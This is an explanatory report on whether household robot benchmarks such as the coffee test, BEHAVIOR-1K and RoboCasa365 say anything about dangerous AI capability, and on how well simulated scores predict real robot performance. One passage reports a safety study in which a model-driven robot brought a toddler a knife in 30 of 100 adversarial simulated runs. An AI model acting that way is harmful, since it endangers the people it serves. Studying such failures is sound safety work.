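# Are household robot benchmarks informative about dangerous AI capability?

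## What the question asks and the terms it needs

The coffee test is a proposed test of machine intelligence in which a robot enters a home it has never seen, finds the kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. People usually credit it to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. It resembles today's household benchmarks, which are fixed sets of domestic tasks on which researchers score robots, in simulation or in real rooms. Some people now cite low scores on these tasks as a sign that AI is still far from dangerous. Others argue that the abilities behind catastrophic risk don't require a body, so a robot's clumsiness is irrelevant.

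### Why a cup of coffee

Wozniak began with a prediction rather than a test. In a 2007 interview with the Brazilian magazine IDG Now, he said "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". Charcoal Design's blog post *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) records his reasoning and disputes it. Wozniak thought that a person spends ten or twenty years learning everything the task requires, from walking through a house to recognising a coffee machine, and that a robot would have to learn all of it too because nobody can program it.

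In October 2009, two years after the prediction, a group of AI researchers met at the University of Tennessee to sketch a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full breadth of human cognitive ability. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* includes one participant's proposal to turn the prediction into a "Wozniak Test", and *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives almost the same rules. The robot starts at the front door of a typical house or apartment. It has to knock or ring, explain itself to the householder, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically, and the householder must have no connection with the team. Adams and colleagues also list smaller hurdles: the robot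 must not bump into pets, must react sensibly if it has knocked at the wrong door, and should be able to work out that a drip pot is usable without its top while a percolator is not.

The researchers in Tennessee chose a physical test because they wanted tasks that a general intelligence could do and a hand-coded, single-purpose program could not. According to the Foresight Institute's account, critics considered the better-known Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, too high a bar. They also objected that it tests the ability to fool a judge as well as intelligence. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, had suggested replacing the Turing test with the jobs that people do for pay, and Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* presents coffee-making as a special case of that idea.

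There were two arguments for using coffee-making as the test. The first was that a robot in a stranger's kitchen has to find the problems as well as solve them, whereas in most AI research of the time a person set up the problem for the machine. The robot also has to combine vision, speech, planning and handling in the right order. The second argument was economic. Engineers could perhaps hand-code most of the skills, but building a coffeemaker into the robot would be far cheaper. On this view, the only affordable way to pass honestly is to build a machine that learns chores in general, as a ten-year-old could after a week of practice in different homes.

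That economic argument is the weaker part, because it rests on what engineering cost in 2009. The Charcoal Design post had already pointed to the gap with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which beat Garry Kasparov without learning chess as a person does, because its programmers had done the learning. Makers of current robots train a model on large numbers of recorded movements, rather than scripting every movement or raising a machine like a child. How much general ability this produces is still unknown.

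The claim attached to the test has also grown. The 2009 proposal called it a *pons asinorum* for embodied AGI, an early hurdle that shows who can go further. Adams and colleagues called it the equivalent of a Turing test for embodied AGI. In the popular version, given in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, a machine has achieved AGI when it can make coffee in a stranger's home. *What Does 'The Woz' Want?* (Weber, 2015) reports that Wozniak himself eventually turned the test into a challenge, daring inventors at a Chicago trade show to build a robot that could brew a perfect cup in his own house. The popular version drops the word "embodied", which matters here because a hurdle for machines with bodies implies nothing about how far a machine without one has come.

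### The parts of a household robot

A modern household robot has three parts. The planner, often a general language model, decides which step comes next in a task such as clearing the table. The robot policy is the learned model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The body is the hardware: joints, hands, cameras and touch sensors.

The planner receives the instruction. In the system that *Pixel* (2026) presents, the planner is Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model from Google. It turns the request into a sequence of skills and judges from the head camera whether each skill is complete. It chooses skills from a fixed library and may not write its own instructions for the policy. If toys and crumbs cover the table, a sensible sequence would be to tidy the toys, clean the table with a handheld vacuum and put the vacuum away. Each skill has a visual condition for completion,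 so tidying the toys is complete when the camera shows them in the basket and none on the table.

Other designs give the planner more freedom. In *Hi Robot* (2025), the planner breaks the request into short commands that it words itself, such as "pick up the cup", then "put it in the sink". It runs less often than the policy, either after a set time or when the user says something new.

Each command then goes to the policy. Most recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which engineers build on top of a model already trained on images and text. *τ0-VLA* (2026) gives the usual formal description. In slightly simplified notation, at time *t* the policy computes

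(*a*ₜ, …, *a*ₜ₊ₕ₋₁) = π(*o*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *c*ₜ)

where *o* is the set of camera images, *s* is the robot's sense of its own joint positions, *c* is the command in words, and the output is a short run of *h* movements. Without a planner, *c* stays "clear the table" from start to finish, and the policy has to infer which stage it has reached while also producing the movements. With a planner, *c* changes as the work advances.

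Finally, the robot's body carries out the movements, and its sensors limit what the policy can detect. The humanoid in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* has cameras in its head and palms and touch sensors in its fingertips, and its policy controls every joint from the legs to the individual fingers. A robot without touch sensors may detect that a glass is slipping only when a camera shows it.

A plate left on the table can therefore have several different causes. The planner may have skipped it or ended the task too early, the policy may have failed to grasp it properly, or the gripper may be unable to hold wet china. A score that records only failure does not distinguish these cases. This matters because only the planner closely resembles the AI systems that people worry could be dangerous.

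The boundary between planner and policy is also becoming less clear. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general language models directly controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints by writing and running code. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) found in *Project Fetch* that the language model Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, completed a set of tasks with a real robot dog about 20 times faster than the fastest human team had less than a year before. An earlier Claude model had got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Ilie and colleagues still stress that language models have not solved robotics.

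### Capability, danger and catastrophe

General capability is the ability that shows up across many unrelated cognitive tests. The idea comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who in 1904 proposed a single factor, *g*, for a person's overall intellectual skill. Later psychologists objected that the pattern is loose. Adams and colleagues note that a person's results in different fields correlate only somewhat, and that the same person can be strong in one field and weak in another. A new language model would show general capability if it beat its predecessor at algebra, translation and legal questions, though nobody trained it for each separately.

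A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute directly to mass harm or to loss of human control. Skilled hacking is the standard example, since a system that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software could help someone shut down a power grid. The term covers what a system can do, not whether it would do it or whether safeguards would stop it.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that harm on that scale happens, for instance that somebody makes an engineered virus with an AI system's help and it kills millions of people. Many robot accidents are serious but far smaller in scale. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which the model Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the figure does not show how often this would happen in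 everyday use. It is still alarming for anyone who wants a robot at home. But the harm would fall on one household, and this report uses "dangerous" to refer to catastrophic risk rather than the kind of danger an unsafe appliance poses.

### When a result is informative

A result is informative about a claim if it ought to change how probable the claim seems. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

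likelihood ratio = P(result if the claim is true) ÷ P(result if the claim is false)

The odds of the claim after a result equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

A robot demonstration video can be striking and still have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts. If a company films 100 attempts and publishes the best, a robot that succeeds 95% of the time is practically certain to produce a successful video, but a robot that succeeds 1% of the time still has a 63% chance of producing one. The likelihood ratio in favor of the better robot is therefore only about 1.6. It would have been 95 if the company had announced a single attempt in advance and the robot had succeeded.

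Two inferences from household robot scores need separate answers. The first is that AI is not yet dangerous, because low scores show that robots cannot do housework. The best-known argument of this kind comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun's remarks about robots and dishwashers. The second is that AI may have become capable enough to worry about if a robot scores high and can manage a stranger's kitchen.

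High and low scores need not be equally strong evidence. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a high household score has a 20% chance of appearing in a world where some AI system has a dangerous capability, and a 5% chance in a world where none does. A high score then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and a low score has a ratio of 80 ÷ 95, or about 0.84. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that such a system exists would move up to about 31% after a high score but down only to about 9% after a low one, because low scores are common in both worlds. Still, anyone who would count a high score as a warning must, to be consistent, count a low score as at least slight reassurance.

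The inferences also differ in scope. A warning needs only one capable system, the one that earned the score, while reassurance covers every AI system, including those never connected to a robot. Reassurance therefore needs some reason to think that the tested robots represent the best of AI. It can also go out of date quickly. The roboticist Benjie Holson devised a set of "Humanoid Olympic Games", with tasks ranging from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a shirt, believing that home robots were 15 years away. Robots beat the test within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

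### From a score to a judgement about danger

Four things have to hold before a household score can bear on danger by way of general ability.

1. The score is sound. Much depends on what counts as success. Full-task success is the share of trials in which the robot meets every goal condition, while partial credit rewards the share of conditions met even if the task is unfinished. In Artificial Analysis' simulated tests the leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0 out of 100 with partial credit but fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes.

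2. The score holds in real homes. A robot policy may do better or worse in simulation than on a real robot, a difference known as the sim-to-real gap. Real rooms differ from one another too. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes the biggest challenge in robotics as generalization, doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects, and ranks it above agility and dexterity. When Epoch AI judges robots, it accordingly looks at transfer to new environments alongside reliability, speed and cost.

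3. The score reflects general ability. It might instead reflect grip strength, camera placement or many hours of practice on one chore. The simulated humanoid gives some reason for doubt. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at working out a sum and setting it on an abacus, yet neither it nor any other model got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine.

4. That ability matters for some route to catastrophe. General ability plausibly helps with hacking or with weapons research, and a bodiless system, one that acts only through text, code, tools and messages to people, could have plenty of it without ever having moved a cup.

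A weakness anywhere in this chain moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. For example, if scores depended only on the quality of the gripper, a low score would be equally probable whether or not dangerous AI existed, no matter how carefully the scores were measured.

The third condition may not apply if the danger is self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that could maintain and expand its own hardware and power supply without human labour. Physical skill could then matter in its own right, even in a machine of modest general ability. The abilities tested in a kitchen are more relevant to that danger, although repairing a power station requires far more skill than loading a dishwasher.

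## How simulated household benchmarks work and what robots score

Most household robot scores come from simulation. To compare two robot policies fairly, researchers need hundreds of trials from matching starting positions, and in a real kitchen someone has to put everything back after each one. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany et al., 2026) also notes that trials with real robots are noisy, which makes systematic comparisons hard to reproduce. A simulator can reset a room in seconds and run many copies of it at once.

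Early household simulators left out most of the physical work. In ALFRED, a benchmark from 2020, a simulated agent followed written instructions for chores such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker. To pick up the mug, the agent only had to mark it in the camera image and issue a pick-up command, and the simulator carried out the action. ALFRED therefore mainly tested the planner. Habitat, which Facebook's AI researchers released in 2019, started with navigation through scanned buildings and added a robot arm two years later. Newer benchmarks usually require the policy to produce the movements of the arms and wheels as well, so comparing their scores with the older ones makes little sense.

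### How BEHAVIOR-1K defines a finished chore

BEHAVIOR-1K is a benchmark from Stanford University. According to the organisers of the BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual competition based on it, the benchmark consists of 1,000 activity definitions, 50 interactive scenes with around 10,000 objects, and a simulator called OmniGibson, which handles liquids and soft materials as well as solid objects. The designers chose the activities by surveying people about what they would want a robot to do for them. *Openpi Comet* (2025), a report on one of the competition entries, describes the activities as the ones people most want robots to help with. Myers, in *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics*, quotes team member Sanjana Srivastava's hope that researchers will "strive to solve tasks that humans need".

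The coffee test was meant to be a task that only a general intelligence could do at reasonable cost. People who answer a survey about chores, by contrast, will tend to name the ones they dislike, so such a survey doesn't favour tasks that require much thought.

Each activity has a definition in BDDL, a formal language in which the goal is a set of logical conditions. A condition is a statement about objects that is either true or false at a given moment. For clearing the table after dinner, a simplified goal might be:

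inside(leftovers, fridge) AND inside(plate, sink) AND inside(cup, sink) AND inside(napkin, bin)

The simulator tracks where every object is and whether it is open, cooked, sliced and so on, so it can check the conditions without a human judge. If the robot puts away the leftovers, the plate and the napkin but drops the cup on the floor, it has met three of the four conditions. It earns 0.75 partial credit, which the organisers call the Q-score, but no full-task success. Some goals allow several solutions, such as using either of two cupboards, and for these the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* uses the version that the robot came closest to meeting. The organisers rank teams by partial credit averaged over all tasks, because it distinguishes between weak policies better than a yes-or-no measure does.

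A robot that finishes half of its trials and achieves nothing in the rest can average 0.5, and so can one that gets halfway every time and never finishes. The score also reflects only the conditions the designers wrote down, so in the example above, smashing a vase on the way to the fridge would not lower it.

### Demonstrations and trials

The policies in the challenge learn mostly from recordings of people operating the simulated robot. The robot has a wheeled base, a bending torso, two arms with two-fingered grippers, and cameras in its head and on both wrists. The operators controlled it through the JoyLo interface and recorded 200 demonstrations of each task. Each recording contains the camera images, joint positions and movements, and labels for the skill in use at each moment. In 2025 a demonstration lasted 6.6 minutes on average, and about 14 minutes for the longest tasks.

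In a trial, the policy has to do one of these same tasks. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) varied only the starting position of the robot and the positions of task-relevant objects. In the standard track, the policy received what the robot's own sensors would detect, plus a number identifying the task. It had twice as long to finish as the average human operator took.

So the robot had seen both the chores and the houses before. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, who won the challenge, write in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) that it "requires very limited generalization". BEHAVIOR therefore does not test whether robots can work in an unfamiliar home, which is the central difficulty of the coffee test. The simulated humanoid tests by Artificial Analysis are stricter in this respect because each language model practises a task five times, keeps only its notes and code, and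 is then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

The time limits in these trials are also generous. The trials measure simulated time, and the simulation pauses while the policy computes its next movement, so a pan on the stove does not burn while the robot waits. The 2026 rules in the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) updates allow one second of accounted time per simulation step. Because 30 steps cover one second of household time, a system can run about 30 times slower than a real robot would have to. The time limit for the longest task is almost 11 hours.

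### The 2025 challenge

Eighteen teams entered the first challenge, which had 50 tasks and 10,000 demonstrations. The winners were three independent researchers who called themselves the Robot Learning Collective. On the held-out test, which had ten trials per task, their policy fully completed 62 of 500 trials (12.4%) and scored 0.26 in partial credit. NVIDIA's team came second with 57 full completions, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Five teams never completed a task in the public evaluation. No team on the organisers' leaderboard reached 15% full-task success, though some secondary reports put success rates in this challenge above 70%.

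The two scores also show that the winning policy did not get far in most of its failed trials. A full success earns 1, so the failed trials must have averaged (0.260 − 0.124) ÷ (1 − 0.124), or about 0.16.

The team started from π0.5, Physical Intelligence's VLA, and made several changes. Because there were only 50 tasks, they first replaced the written instructions with learned codes, one for each task. The policy could then no longer accept an instruction for any other task.

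A second change dealt with ambiguous camera images. The images look almost the same when a robot has just picked up a radio as when it is about to put it down, and the original model often confused the two. Larchenko and colleagues divided each task into 5 to 15 stages and trained the model to estimate the current stage from its cameras. They used a simple vote over recent estimates to filter out errors, then fed the result back into the model as an extra input.

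They also changed how the model generates movements. π0.5 starts from random numbers and transforms them, over several steps, into a short sequence of movements. Normally the random numbers are independent of one another, but real movements are not: a shoulder and an elbow tend to move together, and each position is close to the one before. The team therefore drew the starting noise from the distribution

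*N*(0, 0.5Σ + 0.5*I*)

where Σ describes how the movements in the demonstrations vary together and *I* stands for independent noise. The noise thus already has some of the structure of a real movement, which made training more efficient.

Finally, the researchers wrote a rule for the gripper by hand. The demonstrations contained only successes, so the policy had no examples of missing an object and trying again. When it missed, it closed the gripper on nothing and carried on. A fully closed gripper is usually empty, so the rule opens the gripper when it closes fully. On its project page, the Robot Learning Collective describes the resulting recoveries as robust.

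These changes probably raised the score, although the team lacked the computing power to test each one separately. At least two of them added little to the model's general ability. Removing the language input made the model narrower, and a person, rather than the model, worked out what an empty gripper looks like.

A score of zero on a task can also be misleading. The team found that tasks with this score usually had either one step requiring great precision, which the human operators often failed too, or a sequence slightly too long for the model to follow. Long tasks were harder to finish, but the robot could still earn plenty of partial credit on them.

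### The 2026 challenge

The second BEHAVIOR Challenge kept the 50 old tasks and added 50 new ones. It used seven houses instead of three and provided 20,000 demonstrations, or 1,950 hours. The organisers cut the time limit to 1.5 times the human average and doubled the number of hidden trials per task to 20. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, report the official results alongside their own second-place entry. These are the top three teams on the hidden test in each year:

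| Year | Team | Partial credit | Full-task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Robot Learning Collective | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2025 | Comet | 0.251 | 11.4% |
| 2025 | SimpleAI Robot | 0.159 | 10.8% |
| 2026 | The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2026 | IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026 | Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |

A Huawei team called The North Star came fourth in 2025, with 7.6% full-task success. The best score has roughly quadrupled in a year. Easier tasks don't explain the increase, because on the 50 old tasks alone, the runner-up's system had 38.1% full-task success in the team's own evaluation, even with less time per trial than the 2025 entries. Failures have also changed. By the same arithmetic as before, the 2026 winner's failed trials averaged about 0.39 partial credit.

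The runner-up's entry shows where some of the gain came from. He and his colleagues replaced π0.5 with Cosmos 3, a model that predicts future video frames and movements together. After training on all 100 tasks, this base policy had 21.3% full-task success. The team then trained 17 small sets of additional weights, each for five or six tasks, which raised the figure to 26.9%. They needed 17 sets because 17 of the tasks start in the same kitchen, and tasks that look alike at the start had to go into separate groups. Further weights for picking up, placing, opening and closing, along with settings chosen for each task, raised success to 40.9%. Nearly half of that success rate therefore came from additions to the base policy, and much of it from fitting the system to a known list of chores. The tuning held up on the hidden trials, where the system scored 41.2%.

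Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In 30 trials of each task, the same system always succeeded at picking up trash and storing honey, and never at making pizza or cleaning a trumpet. It received about 0.49 partial credit for putting up Christmas decorations but never fully completed the task. It succeeded once in 30 trials at setting up a coffee station in a kitchen, the task on the list closest to the Wozniak test.

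He and colleagues also mention a success rate of 79.5%, but this counts only the best result for each starting position across many past runs with different settings. The organisers forbid such selection in submissions because it doesn't show how a system typically performs, just as a company's best robot video doesn't. Scores on the public trials can also be inflated, because teams can tune their systems on them. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports 45.4% full-task success on the public trials. An entry that used the same method scored 32.0% on the hidden trials, according to the official results. Overfitting could explain the gap, but the paper may also describe a later version of the system.

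General language models also did surprisingly well. Two of the 2025 winners returned with a new team and came ninth. The team gave 14 difficult tasks to GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2026 (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*). Astra first practised each task on training examples, where it could save the scene, try a grasp, check which goal conditions held, compare its movements with a human demonstration and start again. It wrote down what worked, but its weights stayed the same. In the scored trials it lost these aids and worked from camera images, depth measurements and the robot's joint positions. It issued goals such as a new gripper position, and a conventional controller turned them into joint movements.

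On those 14 tasks, Astra averaged 0.64 partial credit, against 0.11 for the team's trained policy. This comparison favors Astra because the team picked tasks at which the policy was weak. But Astra also did well in a broader evaluation by the SenseNova team, cited by He and colleagues. Given notes prepared from the demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra fully completed 37% of the 100 tasks in one attempt each. That is close to the third-placed team's 39.6%, although a result from 100 trials could easily be off by several points.

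Smaller studies found similar gains from adding a language model. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a system with the language model Kimi K3 as its planner succeeded in 37 of 100 trials on five BEHAVIOR tasks, compared with 7 for π0.5 alone. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), agents practised six of the hardest 2025 tasks for 128 episodes each. They averaged about 0.47 partial credit, with task scores ranging from 0.09 to perfect.

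Speed and cost are the main drawbacks. An Astra trial typically took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the activity would take in real time, and cost tens of dollars. Larchenko and colleagues could run 1,000 trials of their trained policy for about $300. Cost does not affect the score, and neither does slowness, because the simulation pauses until Astra responds.

The same team reviewed its failures on ten tasks in both years. Mistakes in the order of steps dropped from 13 trials to fewer than 7, and the robot fell over less often. Poor dexterity, usually a failure to grasp or place something accurately, accounted for around 30 failed trials in each year. That number did not drop partly because the newer policy reaches the delicate steps more often. Astra also struggled mostly with precise control, for example when pouring.

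### RoboCasa365 and the value of varied training

RoboCasa365 covers only kitchens. Nasiriany and colleagues combined the floor plans of 50 American homes from the property site Zillow with 50 sets of appliances, cupboards and surfaces to make 2,500 kitchens. They kept ten more kitchens, with different fittings, for testing. Of the 365 tasks, 65 need a single skill, such as opening a drawer or turning a knob, and 300 combine several skills. The researchers asked a language model to list kitchen activities, such as brewing coffee or washing dishes, and to outline tasks for each, then wrote the code themselves. They did not survey people about their preferences.

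The robot is a single arm on a wheeled base, and the benchmark reports full-task success without partial credit. Human operators recorded 100 demonstrations for each of 300 tasks. A program also generated over 1,600 hours of synthetic demonstrations by adapting the human ones. The main experiments use 50 test tasks, of which 16 are composite tasks that do not appear in those 300. The best of four policies in the first comparison was GR00T N1.5, a VLA from NVIDIA:

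| Type of task | Kitchens from training | New kitchens | New kitchens, after 500 demonstrations per task there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 43.0% | 41.9% | 68.5% |
| Composite, in the training data | 9.6% | 0.0% | 40.6% |
| Composite, not in the training data | 4.4% | 0.2% | 42.1% |
| All 50 tasks | 20.0% | 15.1% | 51.1% |

The policy in the first column learned only from human demonstrations, while the other two columns also involve synthetic ones, so the change of kitchen may not explain the whole difference between the first two columns. Even so, the 51.1% average depends on hundreds of demonstrations of each task in the kitchens used for the test. Without those demonstrations, the policy could still perform many single skills in a new kitchen but almost never a sequence of them.

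Training on new tasks can also make a policy worse at old ones. Nasiriany and colleagues trained a policy on the single-skill tasks, where its success rate was 41.5%, and then on progressively longer tasks in three further rounds. After the last round, its success rate was only 10.6% on the single-skill tasks and 4.3% on the longest tasks, which it had just been trained on.

The benchmark's most useful result for judging general ability is that training on a wider variety of tasks raised average success on the test tasks. The researchers trained one policy on human demonstrations of 50 tasks and another on demonstrations of 300, then gave both 50 extra demonstrations of each test task. Average success was 34.7% for the first and 40.0% for the second, compared with 21.0% for a policy without the earlier training. The gain from more variety was largest on the composite tasks that neither policy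 had seen before the extra demonstrations, where success rose from 23.8% to 32.3%. With 500 extra demonstrations per task instead of 50, the average gain shrank to 2.5 points.

More tasks also meant about six times as many demonstrations, so the experiment does not fully separate variety from quantity. But quantity alone did not help, since average success with 50 extra demonstrations per task fell from 40.0% to 35.9% when the researchers added the synthetic demonstrations to the 300-task set. They link this drop to the uneven quality of the generated movements.

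## Whether simulated scores predict real performance

The winner of the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge completed nearly half of its trials, all in a simulator. How well this result predicts performance in a real kitchen depends on the sim-to-real gap. Researchers have measured this gap by running the same policies in simulation and on real robots, mostly on short tabletop tasks.

### Where the gap comes from

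Much of the gap between simulated and real performance arises when objects touch. Whether a mug stays in a gripper depends on the exact shape of both surfaces, the friction between them and how much the fingertips deform. Simulators usually replace the objects with simplified shapes and, as the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) explains, check for contact only at discrete moments. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which describes running a simulation-trained policy on a real robotic hand, adds that most simulators simplify friction, stiffness and soft materials to reduce computation. A grasp can therefore hold in the simulator but slip in a real kitchen, or the reverse.

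Cloth is especially difficult to simulate. Grippers usually have no sense of touch, so they close with nearly full force to stop the fabric slipping. *SimWeaver* (2026) explains that this leaves very little room between the jaws for several layers of cloth, and the simulator has to calculate how all the layers press on one another. *SimWeaver* avoids this by switching off collisions between layers close to the jaws, so the simulated fabric can briefly pass through itself there. It reports no measurable loss when the resulting policies were moved to a real robot.

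Simulated camera images also differ from real ones. Simulated rooms tend to look simpler, with less varied lighting, and real lenses distort the image. Researchers often add random noise to simulated sensor readings to prepare a policy for this. But real noise depends on the situation and persists from one moment to the next, so the policy may still fail. *Fail2Progress* (2025) points out that a simulator can report exactly which pixels belong to which object, whereas a real robot has to work this out from partial views of a cluttered scene.

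Real motors also take time to respond, so a command that works in simulation can take effect late on a real arm or make it unstable. Calibrating the simulator can reduce this part of the gap. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company replayed commands from real arms in its simulator and tuned the simulated controller until the simulated arm's movements matched the real arm's to within millimetres.

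In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulated appearance or simulated movement causes more error by running one policy partly in simulation and partly on a real robot. When the policy received real camera images and the real arm copied the joint positions that a simulated arm had reached, performance did not drop. When the policy received simulated images and the real arm determined the movements, performance dropped by about 25% across three tasks. Jain and colleagues conclude that appearance is the main source of error. However, contact between gripper and object was real in the first test, and the second measured success in the simulator, where contact was simulated. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the simulated arm moves realistically, but weaker evidence of how realistic simulated contact is.

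### Two separate problems

Whether a policy trained in simulation works on a real robot is a separate question from whether simulated scores rank policies in the same order as real trials would. A simulator that makes every grasp too difficult might lower all scores by 20 points and still be useful for choosing the best policy. Conversely, a policy might work on a real robot even though worse policies scored just as well in simulation.

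Most of the studies below address the ranking problem, and they mainly use policies trained on recordings from real robots. These policies may do worse in simulation than in reality because the simulator differs from their training data. The BEHAVIOR entries were trained in simulation, so their simulated scores are more likely to overstate their real performance.

### How researchers compare the scores

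Suppose that three policies have the following success rates:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 45% |
| C | 20% | 10% |

The Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. If *R* is a policy's real score, *S* its simulated score, and a bar marks the average over all policies, then

*r* = Σ(*R* − *R̄*)(*S* − *S̄*) ÷ √[Σ(*R* − *R̄*)² × Σ(*S* − *S̄*)²]

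A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. In the example, *r* is 733 ÷ √(867 × 717), or about 0.93. Despite this high correlation, anyone who used the simulator to choose a policy would pick B, which is worse than A on the real robot.

The mean maximum rank violation measures this kind of mistake. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in score from any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these differences over all policies. A and B are in the wrong order and differ by 10 points in reality, so each contributes 10. C is ranked correctly and contributes 0, so the average is about 6.7 points. Some studies also report Spearman's correlation, which applies Pearson's formula to the ranks instead of the scores and is only 0.5 here.

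None of these measures shows whether the simulated scores are too high or too low overall. All three would stay the same if every simulated score in the table were halved again. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, therefore also reports the mean bias error, the average of simulated minus real success. In the example, it is −11.7 points.

### The same policies in both settings

Two older studies established this kind of comparison between simulated and real performance. A 2020 study using the Habitat simulator covered indoor robot navigation, and SIMPLER (2024) covered policies that handle objects. SIMPLER copied backgrounds from photographs to make its scenes look realistic, but this does not work when the camera moves, and most recent VLAs use a camera on the robot's wrist. Its rankings are also imperfect for policies it can test. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*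 (2026) compared SIMPLER's scores for five trained policies with published real results and found a Kendall's τ of 0.60, which means about two of the ten possible pairs were in the wrong order.

Jain and colleagues avoided the camera problem by filming real scenes for a few minutes and turning each video into a three-dimensional copy. They used Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small colored patches that a computer can render from any angle. They also gave each policy brief extra training on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. They then tested the policies in six environments, running 50 simulated and 20 real trials of each policy. The correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.9, and the lowest in any single environment was 0.81. Without the extra training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, but too much extra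 training also lowered it.

The tasks were much simpler than household chores. In the "pan cleaning" task, for example, a policy earned full marks once it moved the sponge into the pan. Jain and colleagues also warn that their tests leave out soft objects and complex contact.

The same policies each ran 4,500 trials on LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, although their real performance ranged from poor to good. More trials would not have separated them, because the benchmark was too easy.

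*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using the same five VLAs. The researchers matched nine tabletop tasks in simulation and reality, then varied the images, the layout, the wording of the instructions and, where the simulator allowed it, the objects. These are the averages over 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials:

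| Simulator | Spearman | Pearson | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 3.0 points |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 6.0 points |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 12.8 points |

Results varied widely around the averages. VLA-Arena ranked all five policies correctly when the wording changed, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when the images changed. A little extra training in the simulator raised REALM's Spearman correlation to 0.875. The real ranking is uncertain too, since it is based on only five real trials for each combination of policy, task and type of change.

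Evidence from household scenes is more limited. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) tested policies in a large collection of simulated rooms and compared the scores with results from RoboArena, a benchmark in which several laboratories test policies on real robots. For picking up objects, the simulated scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real trials. But a simulated pick counts as successful once the object is one centimetre off the surface. For opening and closing things such as drawers, there were fewer real trials, and the paper could establish only a positive relationship with wide error bars.

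*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) also compared its simulated scores with RoboArena's. The two benchmarks ranked four policies in the same order. A random ranking would match one time in 24, so this is encouraging but far from conclusive. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) reports a direct comparison on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded both in simulation and in reality, and a third failed in both. Its developers explain that recreating a simulated scene's textures and camera positions in a real room is very hard, and that they built the system to avoid real tests.

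Simulators can also rank policies well while getting their success rates wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in all but one case, but the order of the policies was mostly right. Simulated and real performance can correlate well even when the objects are soft. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.897, using a simulator built specifically for such objects.

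The most detailed evidence about performance levels comes from X Square Robot, which ran one policy, trained without simulated data, on eight real tasks and on simulated copies of them. Across the tasks, its real and simulated scores correlated at 0.84 for partial credit and 0.74 for full success. The simulator can therefore roughly predict which tasks will be hard, but a test of one policy can't show whether it predicts which of two policies is better.

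On one task, putting a spoon in a bowl, the policy succeeded in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot picked up the spoon on the first attempt, while the simulated one typically needed many more, about ten in the example the company describes. On another task, placing a pair of glasses on a shelf, the policy succeeded in 70% of real trials and none of the simulated ones. After a failed attempt, the simulated glasses could end up with their legs folded, which the policy had not learned to handle. The robot could not simply try again, as it had with the spoon, so a small difference in contact between simulation and reality led to complete failure.

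### When conditions change inside the simulator

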